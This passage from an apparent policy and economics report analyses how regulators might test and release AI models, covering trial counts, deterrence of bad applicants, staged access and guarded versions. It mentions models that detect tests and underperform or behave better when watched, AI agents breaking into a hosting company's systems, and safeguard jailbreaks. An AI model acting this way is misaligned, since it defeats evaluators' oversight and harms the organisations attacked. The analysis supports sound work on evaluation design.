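Noise is no longer ordinary in this sense if strong models deliberately do badly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that models can underperform on tests they detect, so a low score may come from a weak model or a very strong one. If the stricter regulator saw exact results and decided alone, it would release every model up to about 0.55. But if three in ten of the models that score 0.1 were really at 1.0, it would lose slightly by releasing models with that score, while still gaining from releasing a model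 that scores 0.4 and is really at 0.4. It would then need a minimum score for release as well as a maximum. As with the falsified tests discussed earlier, more trials of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

### How many clean trials a release needs

Noise also raises the question of how much testing is enough. Kaur answers it for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

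Suppose a model is either dangerous or acceptable. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous. A regulator that sees the test result should release the model if the odds of danger after testing are no higher than 1/L. Those odds equal O₀ times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. The ratio must therefore be no higher than

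```
τ = 1 / (L · O₀)
```

If a bad release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and a model is as likely to be dangerous as acceptable before the evaluation, τ is 0.01. Release then requires a result at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

When a test produces no harmful outputs, the number of trials needed depends on how often a dangerous model does harm. Kaur compares a model with harm rate p to an acceptable one with half that rate. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ. With even prior odds, this gives the following sample sizes.

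| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean trials needed, L = 10 | Clean trials needed, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The number of trials needed depends much more on how rare the harm is than on the cost ratio. Making a bad release ten times as costly doubles the number here, while making the harm ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is enough only for the first row.

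The number of trials needed also depends on how harmful the acceptable model is. The case that needs 915 trials compares a dangerous model with one that is half as dangerous. If the acceptable model never did any harm, the two would be easier to tell apart, and 459 clean trials would be enough.

A release rule can allow some harmful outputs in testing. Under the same assumptions, one harmful output in 1,053 trials is as reassuring as none in 915. A dangerous model, with a harm rate of 1 in 100, would produce about ten on average in that many trials, so seeing only one is still evidence that a model is safe.

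These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template yields 25 prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction multiplies the required number of trials by 3.4, from 915 to about 3,100. The prompts may also differ from what real users and attackers write, and a clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the kind of prompts tested.

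Better testers can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a team of experts can get harmful help from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If three independent teams with these success rates all fail, that is stronger evidence that the model is acceptable than 915 clean prompts. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. To estimate the 90 percent rate for a real team, testers need a model they know to be dangerous, and the estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves better when it detects the test.

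### Developers who stay away

The odds O₀ should describe the models that developers submit, which may differ from the models they build. A developer that privately doubts its model may not apply for approval if applying is expensive. If such decisions cut the odds of danger among submitted models from 1:1 to 1:10, the regulator would need 458 clean trials in the first row instead of 915.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that knows how good its product is and a regulator that doesn't. The company can apply for approval by paying C for a trial, and it earns R if the regulator approves the product. If a bad product passes with probability α, its maker expects to earn αR − C by applying, so it doesn't apply when α is below C/R.

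For example, suppose a drug trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes 5 percent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the maker expects to gain $40 million and applies. If there are then 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80 percent of the time, 56 percent of approved drugs won't work. Cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5 percent would make applying unprofitable for their makers again.

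The same test can therefore be strict enough for one product and too lenient for a more valuable one. Bates and colleagues show that a regulator should make applying unprofitable for every bad product if it knows nothing about the mix of applicants and wants the best worst-case outcome. In the worst case nearly all products are bad, so any rule that attracts them does more harm than good.

The strictness of the test is part of what deters bad applications. A regulator that sees mostly good ones may be tempted to relax the test, which would weaken the deterrence.

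### How attitude to risk changes deterrence

A developer can't be sure its application will pass, so its attitude to financial risk affects whether it applies. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the pass rate at which the maker of a bad product is indifferent between applying and not applying. That rate is the value the maker would lose if its application failed, divided by the difference in value between passing and failing.

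A company with $20 million, for example, can pay $10 million for a trial and earn $25 million if its product is approved. After the trial, the company will have $10 million if the product fails and $35 million if it passes.

| Attitude to risk | Value placed on wealth w | Indifferent when a bad product passes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | log w | 55% of the time |
| Risk-neutral | w | 40% of the time |
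| Risk-seeking | w² | 27% of the time |

If bad products pass 45 percent of the time, the risk-averse company stays away but the other two apply. To deter all three, the regulator has to get the pass rate below 27 percent. The thresholds for deterring each company are high because the reward is only two and a half times the cost. With a larger reward, all three thresholds would be much lower.

Bates and colleagues prove that any test strict enough to deter a risk-neutral maker of a bad product also deters a risk-averse one. A regulator that doesn't know how risk-averse companies are can therefore assume they are risk-neutral. This assumption doesn't protect it against risk-seeking companies, which the guarantees proved by Shi and colleagues also exclude. That may be a serious omission for AI, given the effects of liability caps and bankruptcy described earlier.

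A company's caution can also keep good products off the market. If a good product in the example passed half the time, the neutral company would apply and the risk-averse one wouldn't. Shi and colleagues warn that a regulator that underestimates companies' caution may set a standard so strict that no company applies.

They also estimate how much a company's caution matters for drugs, assuming a trial costs $200 million and the company starts with $5 billion. Under a simplified rule that requires one strong trial, at most 38.8 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective if companies were risk-neutral and an effective drug earned $25 billion. If companies were highly risk-averse, at most 22.9 percent would be. These are the model's upper limits, so the true shares could be much lower.

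### Larger trials and repeated looks

A real applicant can also choose the size of its trial. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) adds this choice, with a fixed cost of applying and a cost per patient. It also counts the harm from losing good products because the regulator rejects them or their makers never apply.

The paper's main result is that the best standard is never stricter than the one that gives a critical pass rate, however much the regulator fears a wrong approval. At this rate, the maker of a product exactly as good as existing ones is indifferent about applying. Below it, only makers of better products apply, so the regulator approves no bad ones. An even stricter test would only lose more good products.

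Hossain and colleagues compared the model with public figures on drugs and found that the usual 5 percent standard is close to the critical rate at around the median revenue in the categories they examined. For heart drugs, dividing the median fixed cost of $141 million by the median revenue of $3.56 billion gives a similar critical rate of about 4 percent, before counting the cost per patient. For a cancer drug that earns $5 billion, they put the critical rate between 10 and 20 percent, which suggests that the usual standard may discourage some useful drugs with modest sales.

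Hossain and colleagues provide weak evidence that companies behave as the model predicts. They put rough costs and revenues into the model but didn't observe which companies decided not to apply. The fixed costs they use also include research and development, which can't deter a company from applying if it has already spent the money.

Bates and colleagues made a similar calculation, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. If approval requires two successful trials, submitting a placebo that would earn $10 billion if approved loses money on average, but submitting one that would earn $100 billion is profitable. Under a much looser rule requiring only one success in two trials, the $10 billion placebo has an expected profit of $444 million. They note that regulators have occasionally accepted evidence this weak, as with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

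Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study applicants who watch the evidence come in and stop when they like. Such applicants can easily exploit an ordinary test with a 5 percent error rate, because checking after every batch of data gives them more than one chance to get a lucky result.

Their solution uses a running measure of evidence, called an e-process, that starts at 1. If the product is bad, the measure's expected value is at most 1 however the company decides when to stop, so the probability that it ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. If the regulator grants a reward r the first time the evidence reaches a, a bad applicant can expect at most r/a from that reward. For example, if applying costs $10 million, the regulator could grant rights worth $10 million at level 2 and further rights worth $40 million at level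 8. A bad applicant would expect at most $5 million from each, or $10 million in total, so it couldn't profit on average, whatever its plan for stopping.

Chugg and colleagues assume that the applicant pays once, at the start, and can then continue for free. They used simulations to test strategies for applicants, so their work doesn't show how real companies would respond.

### Is an AI evaluation as costly as a drug trial?

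Drug trials deter bad applicants because they are expensive and come late in development. Bates and colleagues collected cost estimates for the final stage that range from about $20 million to more than $300 million. A company pays this before it knows whether it can sell the drug.

An AI developer spends most of its money on training, and has already spent it by the time it has a model to submit. The test itself may cost little. Suppose each trial costs $1 and a release is worth $1 billion. Even a test with 92,097 trials would deter the developer of a bad model only if such models passed less than about once in 10,900 attempts. The dollar amounts are invented, but the ratio between them would have to change enormously before testing fees had much effect.

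Delay can cost a developer far more than fees do, but it is a poor deterrent. If the developer can't release the model without approval, waiting leaves it no worse off than not applying. Delay reduces the value of approval but adds no penalty for failure. It deters the developer only if it ties up something useful, such as engineers or a safer model that could have gone on sale.

Under a voluntary scheme, the effect may even be the opposite of what a regulator wants. A drug company has to apply before it can sell its drug, but an American AI developer can, on paper, release a model without review, so the developers with the most doubts about their models have the most reason to skip it. The threat of export controls reduces that incentive, but officials have to learn that a model is dangerous before they can impose them.

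The rewards also differ. Shi and colleagues assume that an effective drug earns at least as much as an ineffective one, but a dangerous AI model may earn more than an acceptable one. If it would earn twice as much, the regulator has to halve the rate at which dangerous models pass to deter their developers as strongly as if both earned the same.

When tests are cheap, a developer whose model fails can easily try again. If a bad model has a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A regulator could limit the number of attempts or judge the model on all its results combined.

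The regulator could also create the missing cost by requiring a deposit that the developer loses if its model fails. If a release is worth $1 billion and a bad model has a 5 percent chance of passing, the deposit would have to be about $53 million to deter a risk-neutral developer from submitting one. A large company could easily afford that, but a small laboratory with a good model might be unable to raise the money or unwilling to risk it on a noisy test.

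## Partial release as an alternative to yes or no

The rules so far allow only two outcomes, releasing a model or withholding it. A developer can also release a version with extra safeguards, or give the full model to a few customers first. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies before releasing it to the public.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic still offers one model in two versions, Fable, which has safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is less restricted, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organizations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it instead. That model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

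The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside those fields. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Anthropic gives cybersecurity scores only for Mythos, so there is no comparison to show how much capability the safeguards remove in that field.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for this class of model and let only a handful of organizations use it. Less than three months later, in June, the company publicly released a version with safeguards.

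OpenAI's policy has changed in a similar way. The company used to have a threshold rule, saying it would release no model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that rule with two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

The framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably capable model without similar protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The rival's release might also shift the regulator's payoff, since a dangerous model adds less risk when a similar one is already on the market.

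### What the Critical rating required

Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, as Astra can, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

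On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company had already stopped some training for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described revising the framework as future work.

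OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The release followed two days later. Some Astra work had continued under the new controls, so whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends partly on what counts as a halt.

OpenAI released Astra to the public with its most dangerous abilities restricted. Security workers can apply for Daybreak Blue, a less restricted level of access that OpenAI first opened to a small group of testers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra completes two kinds of task at each level.

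| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defenses | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5 percent of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more requests than the standard one.

### Testing on a few users before deciding

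A limited release can also provide information. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can sell its system to some people in a first period, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it based on what happens. A larger first group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the model, the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is about the harm.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why taxes alone fail. A full release earns the developer 4 a year and, if the model is dangerous, causes damage of 14 a year. Society thinks the chance of danger is 50 percent, while the developer thinks it is 10 percent. Releasing the model to a share m of users produces that share of the profit and damage, and has probability √m of revealing whether the model is dangerous.

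Society expects a full release to lose 3 a year, because it earns 4 and does 7 in expected damage, so a trial loses 3m in the first year. If the trial shows whether the model is safe, it is worth 2 in the second year, because there is a 50 percent chance that the model is safe and earns 4. The trial shows this with probability √m, so society's expected gain is 2√m − 3m, which is highest when m is one-ninth.

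Suppose the government taxes the developer for whatever damage occurs. The developer expects to pay only 1.4 a year on a full release, so it releases the model to everyone at once.

Suppose the tax equals the damage that society expects, and the government updates it after the trial. An immediate full release would lose money, so the developer runs a trial. It thinks good news is 90 percent likely, so it values learning the truth at 3.6 instead of 2. It picks m = 0.36, which maximizes 3.6√m − 3m.

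| Policy | Share of users in the first year | Society's expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on actual damage | 100% | −1.00 |
| Tax on expected damage | 36% | 0.12 |
| Regulator sets the size of the trial | 11% | 0.33 |

Guerreiro and colleagues reach the same conclusions in their own model, where taxing expected damage can correct the final release decision but may cause too much experimentation beforehand. They recommend that the regulator make two decisions instead. It first approves the system or requires a trial of a given size, then uses what it learns to allow full release or order a withdrawal. Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" where firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach.

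A trial of this kind works less well for detecting misuse if the first users are vetted security professionals. They may find flaws in the model, but how they use it is little evidence of what criminals would do with it.

### Giving defenders a head start

Early access can also reduce the harm itself by giving defenders time to fix their systems. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has exclusive access to the AI model and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

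Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it. Full liability gives the bank the strongest reason to repair its software, but an attacker who expects those repairs will hurry, and the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. With a longer head start, the best level of liability is the same or higher, because the bank can respond to the incentive while the attacker has no access. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best.

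Delay also makes everyone else wait for access. Gans finds that withholding, staged access or immediate release can each be the best policy, and that a higher value of broad access can justify both a shorter head start and weaker liability. These results apply when the bank's software starts with few vulnerabilities.

The tradeoff over timing is easier to see if we leave out liability and attackers who hurry. Suppose a model will be useful for ten months, and releasing it after t months of defensive access causes expected harm of 1 + 11 × (1/2)ᵗ. Each month of defensive access halves the preventable harm, but a harm of 1 remains because some systems never get repaired.

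| Value of public access per month | Best policy, in whole months |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | withhold |
| 1 | release after three months |
| 5 | release after one month |
| 10 | release immediately |

If a month of public access is worth 0.1, even ten months would be worth only 1, which is less than the remaining harm. If a month is worth 10, delaying release by one month would lose 10 in value and prevent only 5.5 in harm.

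Gans also finds that if AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more cases, but the head start needn't get longer.

### Offering a regulator a range of choices

A developer that doesn't know how much access officials will tolerate could offer them several levels to choose from. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer who offers a menu to someone who can choose any item on it or reject them all. One of the paper's examples is a law that authorizes spending up to some limit and leaves the exact amount to the president.

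A release level of 0 means no release, and 1 means the full release that the developer wants. Only the regulator knows its ideal level, k, and it prefers levels closer to k. It would reject any level above 2k, because 0 would be closer to k.

The developer could offer only full release, or it could offer every level of release from 0 to 1. The table gives the average level for three beliefs about k, which always lies between 0 and 1.

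| Developer's belief about k | Only full release offered | Whole range offered |
|---|---|---|
| Low values more likely, density 2(1 − k) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| All values equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High values more likely, density 2k | 0.75 | 0.67 |

If the regulator is probably cautious, the developer does better by offering the whole range of release levels, because the regulator would usually reject a demand for full release. Kartik and colleagues prove that this menu is best for the developer whenever the density of k decreases over the interval from 0 to 1. The regulator then gets exactly the level it wants, even though the developer wrote the menu. If the density increases over that interval and the developer cares only about the average level, the developer should offer only full release.

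A risk-averse developer fears a veto more, so it gives the regulator more choice. Suppose its loss is the square of the distance from full release. In the middle row, it now strictly prefers to offer the whole range, which has an expected loss of 0.33 instead of 0.50. In the last row, its best menu is every level from 0.5 to 1.

A menu from 0.5 to 1 is the range of decisions the regulator may make, unlike the intervals in earlier sections, which are ranges of test results that lead to release. The theory of such menus doesn't include an uncertain test result, and these menus are also different from the menus of tests described earlier.

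### From one cutoff to a ladder

Partial release can also change a release rule that depends on test results. Take the first example in this report, in which a full release is worth x² − 0.1 to the developer and 1 − 2x² to the regulator. Suppose safeguards halve the harm but reduce the public benefit from 1 to 0.7, because some defenders and researchers lose useful features. Suppose the safeguards also cut the developer's revenue by a fifth. A release with these safeguards is then worth 0.8x² − 0.1 to the developer and 0.7 − x² to the regulator.

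If both sides see the score, the regulator chooses whichever level it prefers, and the developer can decline.

| Evaluation result | Yes-or-no rule | Rule with a guarded version |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | none | none |
| 0.32 to 0.55 | full | full |
| 0.55 to 0.71 | full | guarded |
| 0.71 to 0.84 | none | guarded |
| Above 0.84 | none | none |

Adding the guarded version replaces the interval with a rule that has three cutoffs. A developer that profited from even the weakest models would face one cutoff, at 0.71, under a yes-or-no rule, and two, at 0.55 and 0.84, once it could offer the guarded version. Each additional version can add another cutoff.

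If every score is equally likely, the guarded version raises the developer's expected payoff from 0.068 to 0.105 and the regulator's from 0.176 to 0.205. The developer loses some payoff on models scoring between 0.55 and 0.71, which it could otherwise have released in full, but gains more than that on models scoring between 0.71 and 0.84.

The guarded version is especially useful when a noisy test leaves the regulator unsure. Suppose the true result is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. A full release would be worth 0.28 to the regulator in the first case and −0.28 in the second. These average to zero, so under a yes-or-no rule the regulator has no reason to prefer either answer. A guarded release would be worth 0.34 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, so it is a good choice in both.

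### When pass or fail is still enough

This ladder works only if the regulator can trust the score. Li and Xu show that when the regulator relies on the developer's report, a pass-or-fail test can still be enough, even if the regulator can choose how much to allow. Their Proposition 2 applies to any set of permitted amounts that includes zero.

For example, let a model's score x again be the share of misuse attempts that its safeguards stop, with every score equally likely. The regulator allows an amount of release a, such as the share of customers who get access. The regulator's payoff is (x − 0.5)a − a²/2, so its best choice of a is the average score minus 0.5. The developer's payoff is (x − 0.3)a. If models pass at 0.6 or above, the average passing score is 0.8, so the regulator allows 0.3.

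The developer might want to give passing models that score above 0.8 a higher grade than the rest. If the regulator believed the grades, it would allow 0.4 for the higher grade and 0.2 for the lower. But the developer would always claim the higher grade, as in the earlier example with A and B grades, so the regulator would allow 0.3 for both.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The developer's payoff must be proportional to the amount allowed, which wouldn't hold if a small release cost nearly as much to run as a large one. The regulator's payoff must be linear in x, so the result doesn't cover the risk-averse regulators for whom interval rules are useful. A higher x must also make each extra unit of access more attractive to the regulator. The safeguards in a guarded version reduce harm and revenue by different proportions, so a guarded version isn't equivalent to a smaller amount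 of the full one.

### Leaks, open weights and unequal access

Safeguards can fail, as the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June showed. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the 8.5 percent that Astra did not refuse.

Attackers can also steal the account of a trusted user, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model. Individual users must turn on stronger account security to get Daybreak Blue. Someone can also distill a model by collecting its outputs in bulk, usually to train a copy. TechSpot reported that Anthropic built Fable 5 to monitor for distillation.

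A guarded release can be worse than a full one if its safeguards fail. In the ladder example, suppose attackers get around the safeguards completely while honest users still lose the blocked features. The regulator's payoff is then 0.7 − 2x², or −0.58 at a score of 0.8, compared with −0.28 for a full release. At that score, the regulator should accept the guarded version only if the chance of such a failure is below about 9 percent. At a score of 0.6, it can accept a chance of up to 94 percent, because the model is less dangerous.

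If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and train away its safeguards. The safeguards then offer little protection against a capable attacker, and the developer can't recall the model. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a release can be reversed, so their two-stage policy doesn't work if the first stage publishes the weights. In the trial example, society's expected loss would be 3 in each year, and nobody could stop the damage in the second. A developer could still run a trial on its own servers before publishing anything.

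Safeguards also block some harmless work. The testing group SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3 percent of harmless biology requests, down from 99 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. They refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent. OpenAI warns that its monitoring may interrupt some tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Restricted access also favors organizations that can pass the vetting. Without Daybreak Blue, a small hospital's security team has a model that will rarely show whether a flaw is exploitable, while a large bank may have one that usually will. If a less restricted version later becomes public, attackers can use it against both, but only the bank will have had time to prepare. Admitting more organizations early would reduce this gap but also give attackers more accounts to steal.
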